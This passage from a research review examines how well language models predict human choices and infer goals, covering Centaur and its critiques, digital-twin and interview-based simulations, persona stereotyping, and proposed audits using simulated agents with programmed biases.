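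Researchers could fill this gap by assigning goals at random, for example by telling half the participants to earn points and the other half to finish quickly.

### Predicting choices without the task

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested how much Centaur depends on the text that describes the task. They took the four tasks on which it had predicted people best and changed the text in three ways:

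- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each round.
- They removed everything except the keys the participant had pressed.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to choose J every time.

If Centaur relied on understanding the task, it should have failed in all three cases. It still predicted people's choices better than the hand-written models on all four tasks, both when the instructions were removed and when it was told to choose J. On two of those tasks, it also beat the original Llama, which had the full text. When given only the keys people pressed, it beat the hand-written models on two tasks. Its predictions were always best with the intact text, so it used some of the missing information.

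Earlier key presses can help predict the next one because people repeat themselves. If someone presses the same key as last time in 80% of rounds, a model given only the last press can reach a loss of 0.50 with no information about what the keys do. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) reached a similar conclusion. Centaur beat hand-written models even with no task description, and did worse than them on other tasks when its text left out the earlier choices.

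The instruction to choose J is especially relevant to goal inference because comparing goals also depends on changing a sentence in the prompt. If that sentence has little effect on Centaur's predictions, every goal gets a similar likelihood. The parallel is imperfect, though, since pressing J is hardly a goal and no participant had received that instruction.

One weakness of the critique is that its four tasks appear to be the ones where Centaur's lead over the hand-written models was largest, so Centaur could lose a lot of accuracy and still beat them. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who thinks the critique doesn't refute the wider research program but does "shift the burden of proof". Centaur's creators had not answered Live Science's questions when the article appeared.

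Their original paper contains a partial answer, because Centaur also played three games in it using its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In a game with two slot machines, it earned an average of 54.1 points, close to people's 52.8. A model that only repeated key presses would probably have earned less, since its choices wouldn't have depended on which machine gave more points.

### Small models and a wider test

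A fuller answer comes from Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and removed parts of the text in 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

Retention = (loss from guessing − loss with the reduced text) / (loss from guessing − loss with the full text)

The last column of the table shows their results as losses on a hypothetical two-choice task, where the loss is 0.44 with the full text and 0.69 with guessing.

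| Text given to the model | Retention | Loss in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| No instructions | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Minimal instructions, with phrases such as "a shape" and "some points" in place of details | −0.12 | 0.72 |
| Minimal instructions and earlier choices only | −0.26 | 0.76 |

Without the details of what participants saw and what happened after each choice, the models did worse than guessing, so earlier choices can't account for most of their accuracy. Those choices may still contain information, because the models had never seen such stripped texts in training and may have been confidently wrong about them. A model trained only on key presses might do better than chance.

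This largely answers the objection that such models just continue a pattern of key presses, at least for the smaller models that Oh and Gobet tested. It is less reassuring for goal inference, because the instructions usually state the participant's goal, and removing them reduced the advantage by only 16%. One would expect this small drop from the training data. In one of Liu and Ding's tasks, each round's text reports how many points the participant would have earned by planting a tree, so the model can infer the goal without the instructions. Training therefore gave it little incentive to learn what would happen if the goal changed but the trees stayed the same.

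### Does prediction amount to explanation?

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, but several cognitive scientists object. Bowers and colleagues value the dataset but dispute that claim in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025). In *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Orr, Cranford and colleagues argue that a theory of cognition has to rule some behavior out. No serious theory allows memories that become easier to recall over time, but Centaur could learn that pattern as easily as the real one if it were in the data. Critics cited by Science (2025) noted that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and respond at superhuman speed.

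Such errors can matter even to someone who only wants to infer goals. An observer who expects people to remember twenty digits will conclude that a person who forgot the last ten wasn't trying.

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes between predicting a choice, giving a plausible reason for it, and identifying what caused it. Someone may take the certain 3 points because she dislikes risk, because she ignores the exact odds, or by accident. A model can predict her choice without identifying which of these caused it. Wang would test a proposed cause by changing something that should affect the choice only if that cause is right. To test sensitivity to losses, for instance, a researcher could present the same outcomes as losses instead of gains.

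Goal inference needs a model whose predictions stay accurate when the goal changes, and accuracy under one fixed goal is weak evidence of that. A model with the correct mechanism would be much more likely to stay accurate, but goal inference doesn't require a full theory of the mind, because a likelihood is only a prediction.

Centaur can help researchers write such a mechanism down. In one experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. DeepSeek-R1 suggested that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues turned this into a formula, then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well but the formula didn't. In those cases, people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. When they replaced the strict rule with a weighted average, the formula's Akaike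 information criterion (lower is better) fell from 181.7 to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's 72.5. Unlike Centaur, the new formula has an explicit noise parameter like β.

### Equations as instructions

Another way to keep the assumptions visible is to give a language model a formula from psychology and tell it to behave accordingly. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, did this with criminal trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A prosecutor reveals evidence in stages, and a language model playing the court updates its belief that the defendant is guilty. One of the formulas adds two exponents to Bayes' rule:

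P(guilty | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | guilty)^b × P(guilty)^a

Suppose the prior probability of guilt is 20% and the evidence is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty. With both exponents at 1, the court follows Bayes' rule and reaches a posterior of 50%. A court that underreacts to evidence (b = 0.5) reaches 33%, and one that gives too little weight to the prior (a = 0.5) reaches 67%.

Large models could roughly follow such formulas when prompted, but small ones couldn't. Reinforcement learning reduced the small models' error by 26.5% on parameter values not used in training. Cheng and colleagues then trained small models as prosecutors. Those trained against several kinds of court shifted beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than those trained against only Bayesian courts, and were also better at persuading GPT-5-mini.

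These results measure how well a model follows a formula. They don't show that any real court updated its beliefs that way. Unlike Centaur, the approach has adjustable settings for biases, but someone again has to decide which biases to include.

### Excess rationality and new settings

Fine-tuning probably reduces excess rationality in familiar experiments. Psych-101 includes choices13k, the gambles that Liu, Geng and colleagues used, and training improved the fit to human choices in every experiment. But none of these studies reports how closely Centaur's predictions still follow expected value, and the better fit could also come from better estimates of how noisy people's choices are. Centaur also had the advantage of starting from a base model.

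Some evidence suggests that the benefit carries over to new tasks. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, the study behind the Psych-201 results, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested Centaur on tasks outside its training data. Fine-tuning had improved its predictions of people by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). Training for step-by-step reasoning worsened other models' predictions by an average of 0.14 standard deviations, although the two figures come from different models and sets of experiments.

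Small models trained on human choices transfer less well to unfamiliar experiments. With enough trainable weights, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters matched Oh and Gobet's reproduction of Centaur on familiar experiments. All fourteen of their models beat the best untuned model, which had 14 billion parameters, on the familiar experiments, but only three did on eighteen unfamiliar ones. A designer who needs likelihoods for a new kind of situation may therefore do better with a large untuned model than with a small one trained on human choices.

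Adding more participants from the same experiments helped less and less. Oh and Gobet suspect that a wider range of experiments would help more, but they didn't test this. They also found that fine-tuning reduced performance on tasks far from the training data, whereas Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur's scores on standard machine-learning benchmarks stayed stable. Even the unfamiliar tests were psychology experiments with explicit instructions and a few permitted responses, so they are weak evidence of how such a model would interpret someone searching her own kitchen.

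## Predicting a particular person rather than a typical one

An assistant helping someone in their kitchen has to interpret that particular person, but most of the tests so far measured how well a model predicts people in general. That can mean matching only the average response, or also the spread of responses, including how often people give less common ones. Neither requires the model to predict how a particular person will respond.

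Imagine an office where 60 of 100 people always drink coffee and the other 40 always drink tea. Three predictors guess what each person will have:

| Predictor | Predicted share of coffee | Right about each person |
|---|---|---|
| Says "coffee" for everyone | 100% | 60% |
| Says "coffee" for 60% of people, picked at random | 60% | 52% |
| Knows each person's habit | 60% | 100% |

The random predictor gets the average and the spread right but does worst on individuals. If 60% of people choose coffee, a model that gives everyone a 60% probability of choosing it is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish between people, like the model that gave the same prediction for every slot-machine player. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), is 0.24 for this model and 0 for one that predicts every person's choice correctly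 with certainty.

Knowing a particular person's preferences can change the goal an observer infers from her actions. If a colleague starts making tea, an observer who knows only what percentage of people drink tea will conclude that she wants a cup, while one who knows that she never drinks it will conclude that she is making it for someone else.

### Simulations built from two-hour interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults individually in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Each participant talked to an AI voice interviewer for roughly two hours about their life and their views on society. They then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes) and a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later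 they repeated everything except the interview.

To simulate a participant, the researchers told Claude Opus 5.5 to answer as that person would, based on one of five sets of information: demographic details, a short self-description, answers to other survey questions, the interview transcript, or the transcript and survey answers together. The prompt never included the participant's recorded response to the survey question being predicted, and the researchers removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. A transcript could still reveal an answer if the participant had mentioned it while talking about something else.

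The table shows accuracy on the General Social Survey. The last column divides each figure by 79.5%, the rate at which participants gave the same answer two weeks later.

| Source of the predictions | Accuracy | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 35.0% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
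| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% |
| The participants, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Dividing by people's own consistency is reasonable, since a simulation can't be expected to predict random changes of mind. But it gives every method a high score, even one that predicts the same answers for everyone. A more informative measure starts from the score for always predicting the most common answer and calculates how much of the remaining 20.2 points each simulation gained. The simulation using demographics gained 5%, the one using the interview gained 50%, and the one using both the interview and the survey gained 67%.

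People's consistency in their own answers isn't an upper limit on prediction accuracy either. As with the life stories, always guessing the likelier answer can predict a person's first answer more accurately than that same person's second answer does.

The study has circulated under several titles, which makes it look like more evidence than it is. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) cites it as *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, and *Identity from the Outside* (2026) quotes earlier normalized scores of about 85% for interviews and 70% for demographics. All these figures come from the same participants.

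The interview helps partly because it contains some of the answers. According to Park and colleagues, the transcripts state the answer to about one survey question in ten and give a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. A random fifth of the transcript was enough for 67.1% accuracy, so a much shorter interview might capture most of the benefit.

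The detailed information didn't help with the economic games, the part of the study closest to goal inference because participants' choices affected their earnings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for simulations from demographics and 0.29 for simulations from the interview and survey. Predicting the sample average for everyone gave 0.28, and the participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. What people say about themselves may not reveal much about how they will divide money with a stranger. The simulated players also stayed closer to the choices that maximize earnings than the real participants did, however much information about the person the model was given.

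Three of the researchers later cofounded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behavior.

### Digital twins and differences between people

Digital twins, which are language models prompted with a real person's earlier answers, gave a less favorable result. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions, including personality tests, cognitive tests and economic choices. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. GPT-4.1, acting as each person's twin, answered the same questions.

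| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, with that distance measured as a fraction of the answer scale's width. The hundreds of additional answers barely improved accuracy, but they improved the correlation, which measures whether people who score higher on an outcome have twins who also score higher.

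Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve while average error stays the same. Suppose two people with the same demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might both answer 3, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. The average error is 1 point either way, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order. A correlation of 0.20 is still weak, since it explains only about 4% of the variation between people. Other models and settings raised it to 0.232 at best, and Centaur did worse than GPT-4.1 as the basis for a twin.

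Digital-twin studies can also report much higher correlations by calculating them across questions for one person. Peng and colleagues note that Park and colleagues did this. A model that gives the typical answers for everyone, such as loving their children and disliking queuing, will do well on that measure without any information about the individual.

The twins' answers also varied too little, with a smaller standard deviation than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a full twin's answers differed from the person's by 0.252 on average, but from the demographic twin's by only 0.132. Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins rely on stereotypes. These distances probably exaggerate how much they do, because people answer inconsistently, so even a perfect twin would differ from them somewhat, whereas two twins from the same model tend to answer alike. Better evidence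 for the conclusion is that full and demographic twins were almost equally accurate.

Park and colleagues ran a similar test with more encouraging results. Their simulations based on demographics agreed with a simulation given no information about the person 75% of the time, and with the person 61% of the time. With the interview and survey, agreement with the no-information simulation fell to 64% and agreement with the person rose to 73%. Detailed information can outweigh a model's default answers.

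The two studies differ in too many ways to show why. Park and colleagues used a newer model and mostly predicted attitudes close to what participants had already discussed. Peng and colleagues chose unfamiliar tasks, which is closer to what an assistant faces when someone does something new. The source of the personal data may matter less. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) built twins from a German household panel that was not designed for this purpose, and reports accuracy and correlations of the same order of magnitude as for twins built from data collected specifically to create them.

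Both studies found that simulations fit some groups better than others. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. In Park and colleagues' data, the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted education groups was 6.9 points with demographics alone and 2.7 points with the interview and survey.

### Personas that exaggerate a group

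A model given little information about a person beyond a group they belong to may predict nearly the same answer for every member of that group. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) proposed a way to evaluate this kind of caricature. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) warned that language models used in place of human participants can flatten identity groups, making their members too alike, and can also misportray them, giving them views that real members don't hold.

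Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, measured how much decisions depend on a persona's group. They tested six language models, including GPT-4o, on four decisions, such as whether to evacuate before a possible flood or join a protest that a community safety group has advised against. For each gender, racial group or political position, a model wrote 100 personas and then made each persona's decision. The researchers calculated:

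Disparity = highest rate of a decision in any group − lowest rate in any group

With GPT-4o, the disparity averaged 0.549 and was statistically significant in 11 of 12 combinations of decision and type of group. All the Black and Native American personas joined the protest, while 99 of 100 Asian personas did not. Of the 200 conservative personas, 198 chose to train as a plumber instead of an astronaut.

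The decisions were also inconsistent. When the personas specified only gender, 73% evacuated, but when they specified only politics, 38.6% did. Every conservative persona would also have a gender, so GPT-4o seems to have treated whichever group the prompt mentioned as the main fact about the person.

Part of the effect comes from how the researchers generated the personas. They asked the model to describe how likely each person would be to evacuate, so the stereotype could enter the description before the model predicted the person's decision. In the flood scenario, GPT-4o showed no significant differences by gender or race when the prompt gave only a name and a group.

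Li and colleagues write in their abstract that the models "markedly amplified" real differences between groups, but the evidence for that is limited. They found enough earlier research to check six of the differences, and GPT-4o had the direction right in all six, but they acknowledge that they could not compare the sizes. Still, a split of 100 to 1 is hard to believe of any real groups. A model can produce one from a small difference if it always picks the likelier action. If 55% of one group and 45% of another would join a protest, such a model will predict that everyone in the first group joins and nobody in the second does.

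The study also shows that asking a model about its assumptions may not reveal associations that its own likelihoods imply. In an inverse modeling test, Li and colleagues told GPT-4o what someone had decided and asked which group the person most likely belonged to, with "unknown" as a possible answer. The disparity was significant in only one of 12 cases. But the persona test is forward modeling, from group to decision, and if a designer used GPT-4o's decisions in that test as likelihoods and applied Bayes' rule with equal priors, the result would be a 99% probability that someone who joined the protest was Black rather than Asian.

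### One reply from two guests

In goal inference, a demographic cue can change what an action seems to mean. Suppose a hotel assistant offers a guest a room overlooking the car park, and she replies, "That's fine." She may be happy with it, or she may want another room and be too polite to ask. A model that has absorbed the stereotype of British understatement will interpret her reply differently if she has a British passport. All the numbers in this table are invented, and the two goals have equal priors:

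| Behavior model | P("That's fine", if happy) | P("That's fine", if she wants another room) | Posterior for wanting another room |
|---|---|---|---|
| American guest | 0.90 | 0.20 | 18% |
| British guest, real habit | 0.90 | 0.30 | 25% |
| British guest, exaggerated habit | 0.90 | 0.80 | 47% |

If unhappy British guests really are a little less likely to complain, the assistant should take that into account when it knows nothing else about the guest. Ignoring it would make the assistant wrong about British guests slightly more often. The rise from 18% to 25% is therefore justified, but the further rise to 47% is an error. If unhappy British guests were just as likely to complain as others, any difference between the assistant's estimates for the two guests would be an error.

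Even an accurate figure for the group becomes misleading if it outweighs what the guest has shown. A simple way to combine the two is:

Estimated rate = (k × group rate + times she did it) / (k + occasions observed)

Here k is the number of observations the group figure counts as. It should be large if group members are much alike and small if they differ. Suppose k is 6, and on four earlier occasions the guest wanted something changed and asked for it directly. Her estimated rate of saying "That's fine" when she is unhappy falls from 0.30 to 0.18, and the posterior for wanting another room falls from 25% to 17%. If the assistant started from the exaggerated rate of 0.80, the same four occasions would lower the posterior from 47% to only 35%, so individual evidence does correct a stereotype, but slowly if the stereotype is strong.

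A misread hotel guest suffers a minor annoyance, but a misread patient may wait longer for care. A hospital assistant that assumes people in some group exaggerate pain would treat the same complaint as less urgent when it came from them, even from a patient who had never exaggerated. That error also wrongs the patient, because she is judged by other people's supposed habits and may have no chance to show that she doesn't share them. When the stakes are this high, a designer has good reason to leave group membership out of the likelihood and have the assistant ask another question, even if the group difference is real.

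The purpose of the prediction also matters. Li and colleagues argue that developers should reduce differences between groups that don't match reality, but that simulations may need to keep some real ones. If women do evacuate more than men, a planner estimating how many people will leave a district needs to know that. But the difference would be a poor reason to assume that a particular man wants to stay.

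### Learning from a person's own judgments

The obvious remedy is to give the model examples of what the person has done. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of chatbot replies and chose the one they preferred or "neutral". Some judged which reply was more helpful, some which was less harmful, and ten did both. They also watched replays of their work and explained their decisions. A language model then received one to eight of an annotator's judgments and predicted others.

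In the best overall setup, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received eight judgments with the annotator's explanations. Its accuracy rose from 48.2% without examples to 58.1% on harmlessness, and from 50.0% to 55.8% on helpfulness. He and colleagues picked this setup after seeing the results of 64 combinations, so a new test might show smaller gains. Across all combinations, the gains averaged 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness. Explanations helped most, but they took about five times as long to collect as records of clicks and reading times. Those records often made predictions worse.

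Some of the benefit came from information about the particular annotator, because PersonaJudge did better with that annotator's own examples than with other people's, by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. But it was not significantly better than always predicting the annotator's most frequent answer. When annotators disagreed with the majority, PersonaJudge predicted their answer 36–37% of the time. He and colleagues point out that a predictor based on the majority view would score zero on these cases, but random guessing among three answers would score 33%, so PersonaJudge learned little about what made an annotator's judgments unusual.

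Learning from other people's answers to the same questions can also help. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open-weight model on other participants' interviews and answers, which raised its accuracy on the General Social Survey from 69.0% to 75.2%. With demographics instead of interviews and surveys, the fine-tuned model reached only 62.2%. A conventional statistical model scored 72.6% from demographics and other survey answers. An assistant in a new situation usually has no record of how others responded.

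### Fitting a type to observed choices

Another approach summarizes a person's choices as a few adjustable traits. Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, had GPT-4.1 play economic games after giving it a profile such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5". They call the list of numbers in a profile a type vector. Five traits with five levels each give 3,125 possible profiles, and for each person the researchers looked for the profile that brought the model's choices closest to that person's.

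They fitted profiles to 1,734 people who had each played at least five roles in these games. Without a profile, GPT-4.1's choices differed from the median person's by 28.8% of the range of possible choices. The best profile with a single trait reduced this difference to 13.2%, and using more than three traits helped little. No profile brought the difference within 10% for 448 people, about a quarter of the total.

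The researchers also tested the profiles on choices not used to select them, since a close fit to the choices that were used proves little. They left out one game at a time, fitted each person's profile to their choices in the other games, and predicted the missing choice. The average error was 1.11 times that of a machine-learning model trained on other people's choices in the missing game. Using a randomly chosen person's choice as the prediction gave 1.43 times the error.

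This is good for a method that used no human data from the missing game, though the 1.11 figure is based on whichever number of traits worked best in each game. The figure also doesn't show that the profiles can tell people apart. If choices were spread evenly over the range, always predicting the middle would have three-quarters of the error of copying a random person, or about 1.07 on the same scale, which is slightly better than the profiles.

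For goal inference, a designer could keep a probability for every profile instead of picking the best one:

P(profile | past choices) ∝ P(profile) × the product of P(choice | profile) over the past choices

The likelihood of a new action would then be an average over profiles, weighted by these probabilities. Like β, the traits would be visible and adjustable, and the person's own choices would gradually replace the model's initial assumptions. Jackson and colleagues did not test this version. It would also need probabilities for choices instead of the few samples they took per profile.

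The names of the traits need more cautious interpretation than the numbers. Jackson and colleagues also tried traits with no plausible link to the games, such as a preference for the color orange or for milk in coffee. Economic traits did better once profiles contained two or more traits, but even one unrelated trait improved the fit substantially, because changing its level made GPT-4.1 play differently. A profile with high altruism may therefore predict that someone will share her winnings without showing that she cares about the other player.

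## Testing hidden assumptions with artificial agents whose goals are known

Nobody can check whether a profile with high altruism describes a player's real motive, because nobody knows what she wanted. Every test of goal inference on real people has this problem. If a language model concludes that a shopper wanted the cheaper jam and she says she didn't, either the model or the shopper may be wrong. A simulated person's goal is known because a programmer chose it.

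Simulated people can also help expose a language model's assumptions. Researchers specify β when they write a behavior model by hand, but they have to work out from a language model's answers how reliable it assumes people are.

### From a posterior back to β

Suppose a language model reads that the woman at the fork turned left, towards the coffee shop. The prompt gives equal priors for coffee and tea, and the drink she wants is worth 1 more to her than the other. The model reports a posterior of 0.88 for coffee. Reversing the noisy-rationality calculation gives the β that an observer would need to reach the same answer:

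Implied β = log(posterior / (1 − posterior)) / value gap

Here that is log(0.88 / 0.12) / 1, or about 2. A posterior of 0.62 would imply β = 0.5.

When the model is nearly certain, the estimate of β is sensitive to small changes in the posterior. A posterior of 0.99 implies β = 4.6, and 0.995 implies 5.3. If AutoToM's 0.998 for Mark and the microwave had been rounded to 1.00, no finite β would fit. A tester should therefore use choices with little at stake, so that the posterior stays well away from 0 and 1.

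The model may also ignore the stated priors. To check, the tester can also describe a right turn. Suppose the model gives coffee a probability of 0.92 after a left turn and 0.17 after a right turn. These are 2.44 and −1.59 in log-odds. Half their difference is the implied β, 2.0. Half their sum is 0.43, which means the model started with a probability of about 0.61 for coffee instead of the stated 0.50.

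Varying the value gap shows whether noisy rationality describes the model's assumption at all. An observer might instead assume that people choose wrongly 12% of the time, however much is at stake:

| Value gap | Posterior for coffee, β = 2 | Posterior for coffee, fixed 12% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The two observers agree only in the middle row, so a single question can't tell them apart.

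### Adding programmed flaws

A full test would go like this:

1. Write programs that act as simulated people. Each has a goal from a fixed list and a known flaw, such as random error, planning only a few steps ahead, present bias (overweighting immediate rewards) or a false belief.
2. Run the programs in many situations and describe what they do in plain sentences, without mentioning the goal or the flaw.
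3. Give the language model each description and the list of goals, and collect its posterior using the same readout that the finished assistant will use.
4. Calculate the posteriors of many hand-written observers, each with a different β or assumed bias, and find the one that comes closest to the language model. Check the match on new situations.
5. Score how much probability the language model gave to the true goals.

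The match identifies the assumption implicit in the language model's inferences about goals, and the score measures how much that assumption reduces their accuracy. The theorem that behavior alone can't reveal goals doesn't prevent this test, because the tester already knows the agents' goals.

Present bias is one reason the tester needs more than one kind of situation. Evans and colleagues divide a future reward by 1 + k × delay, where k sets the strength of the bias. Their simulated diner, Alice, sets out for a vegetarian cafe but gives in when she reaches a donut shop on the way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cafe is worth 10 to her, the donuts are worth 6, and k = 1. When she is three steps from the donut shop and five from the cafe, the donuts are worth 1.5 after discounting and the cafe 1.67, so she heads for the cafe. At the door of the donut shop, the donuts are worth 6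 and the cafe, still two steps away, is worth 3.3.

An observer who sees only the choice at the door has to decide whether she prefers the cafe (10 against 6) or the donuts (the reverse). With equal priors, the probability that she prefers the cafe is:

| What the observer assumes | If she goes in for a donut | If she walks on to the cafe |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy rationality, β = 0.5 | 12% | 88% |
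| Noisy rationality, β = 0.05 | 45% | 55% |
| Present bias, β = 0.5 | 45% | 92% |

If a language model answered 45% after the donut, this could mean that it allows for temptation or that it treats people's choices as almost random. Its answer when she walks on distinguishes the two, because resisting temptation is strong evidence only to an observer who expects people to be tempted. A prior in favor of the cafe could produce the same pattern, so the tester should also swap the shops. The prior would still favor the cafe, but present bias would make walking on to the donuts the more revealing choice.

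False beliefs can be tested in a similar way. In another example by Evans and colleagues, a diner reaches the cafe by a long route that avoids the donut shop. If the route also leads towards a closed noodle shop, she may be avoiding temptation, or she may want noodles and not know the shop is closed. A good observer should give both explanations some probability until it learns whether she knew.

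### LAIP and other partial tests

None of the experiments discussed here runs this whole test on a language model. The closest is the restaurant experiment by Gelpí and colleagues, which uses a method called LAIP (LLM-Augmented Inverse Planning). At each step of the diner's walk, LAIP calls the language model separately for each hypothesis about her tastes, and a program then applies Bayes' rule.

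Doing the arithmetic outside the model matters for an audit, because a tester who sees only the model's final posteriors could mistake bad arithmetic for a strange belief about people. Gelpí and colleagues also gave each language model its own likelihoods and had it calculate the posterior. The correlation with the ideal observer stayed high for GPT-4o, at 0.97, but fell from 0.62 to −0.02 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.68 to −0.06 for Gemma 2.

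In one comparison, the researchers kept the diner's moves the same but left the Japanese restaurant open. The probability LAIP gave to her liking Japanese food best and Chinese second fell from 48.4% to 0.3%. With the restaurant open, LAIP gave 41.8% to three hypotheses under which she chooses at random, has no firm favorite or takes whatever is convenient. GPT-4o's likelihoods evidently reflect an assumption that people don't walk away from their favorite restaurant when it is open.

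But the researchers wrote the walks by hand instead of generating them from diners with programmed flaws. They also used only one ideal observer, which assumes that the diner has a 1% chance of making a random move. Under that assumption, a diner who knows her favorite is open and has two rooms to choose from would pick the right one about 99.5% of the time, which corresponds to β = 5.3 at the fork. A high correlation with this observer doesn't establish that GPT-4o assumes the same reliability. Anyone with the data could recalculate the ideal posteriors for other error rates and see which rate best fits GPT-4o's answers.

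LAIP's results on MMToM-QA show how errors can suggest a hidden assumption. Using GPT-4, LAIP answered 80.4% of the questions correctly when someone closed a container without taking anything. When the person walked towards a container without knowing that it held one of the candidate objects, LAIP scored 46.6%. Its likelihoods seem to account for rejected objects much better than for false beliefs, though multiple-choice scores don't measure how strong either assumption is.

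Other researchers have used programmed agents to test hand-written observers. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, wrongly assuming that the agents were noisily rational harmed inference far more than differences between the agents' biases. The same simulations could test a language model if someone replaced the hand-written observer with the model and described the agents' behavior in words.

A more ambitious approach is to learn the biases instead of testing for them. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan) reports that Shah and colleagues (2019) proposed learning people's biases from demonstrations on similar tasks, but concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. An audit is easier in this respect, because the tester supplies both the goals and the candidate biases.

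### Installing a preference to check the measurement

Before trusting an audit's estimate of β, a tester should find out whether the procedure can recover a value that is already known. Buchanan and Foster did this for risk aversion. They described the value of an investment as:

Value = expected return − r × (variance + expected return²)

A higher r means more aversion to risk. For example, one investment might return 8% on average with a standard deviation of 10, and another 12% with a standard deviation of 40. The riskier one is worth 3.84 more at r = 0.0001 but 3.11 less at r = 0.0045.

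Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned two copies of a small Llama 3.1 model, one towards each of these values of r. Training adjusted the log-odds between answers A and B until they were proportional to the difference in value. The researchers then estimated r from choices that hadn't appeared in training, and obtained 0.000087 (13% below the target) and 0.00456 (1% above). Both differences are more than three times the standard error, so either the training or the estimation has a slight bias, but the method clearly distinguishes the two models.

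This experiment installed and measured the model's own taste for risk, not its assumptions about other people. An equivalent check for goal inference would be to train a model to give the likelihoods of an observer who assumes β = 2, then see whether the audit returns 2. Success would validate the measurement, but it would not show that an ordinary language model has a stable β.

### What an audit can't settle

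The calculation at the fork depends on fixing the value gap at 1. Under noisy rationality, choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the value gap, so a posterior of 0.88 fits β = 2 with a gap of 1, β = 1 with a gap of 2, or β = 0.2 with a gap of 10. If the prompt says only that the woman prefers one drink, the language model's answer could reflect a mild preference or a strong one, and the tester can't separate the strength of her preference from how reliably she acts on it. Stating the stakes in dollars helps, though the model may not treat $20 as worth twice as much to her as $10.

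Buchanan and Foster faced the same trade-off. The scale that converts value into log-odds was nearly forty times as large for Gemma 4 as for the small Llama, and with sampled choices it can't be separated from the temperature unless the temperature is known. They could still estimate r because it is a ratio, so the scale cancels. The scale can also cancel in comparisons between prompts. If the log-odds for coffee halve when the prompt adds that the woman is tired, and her tastes haven't changed, the model treats her as half as reliable when tired.

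Wording is harder to control for. A description with a grid, a score and an "agent" resembles a textbook exercise, so a language model may give the textbook answer even if it assumes something quite different about a neighbor looking for lunch. The tester can retell the same events as an everyday story and compare the values of β implied by the model's answers to the two versions. If the values differ a lot, the model has no single hidden assumption, and the only useful estimate is the one for the kind of description the assistant will receive.

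Buchanan and Foster found sensitivity to option order and inferior alternatives, which can also distort the estimate. With two identical investments, GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet nearly always picked the same label. GPT-4o's average score on the test with an inferior third investment corresponds to a shift of about 1.7 in log-odds. If an irrelevant third goal had the same effect at the fork, an implied β of 2 could become 0.3 or 3.7.

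A language model could also pass the tests for every programmed flaw and still misjudge people, who may make mistakes the tester did not include. When Hong and colleagues had ten people land a simulated spacecraft, the players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An audit with short-sighted and forgetful artificial pilots would not have tested for that mistake, so comparisons with recorded human choices, such as the gambles, are still necessary.

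### How much a wrong behavior model matters

Whether such errors ruin the inference depends on what else the observer can assume. Hong and colleagues prove both a pessimistic and an optimistic result. They measure a behavior model's error as its divergence from the person's real behavior, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the person's probability of taking an action to the model's.

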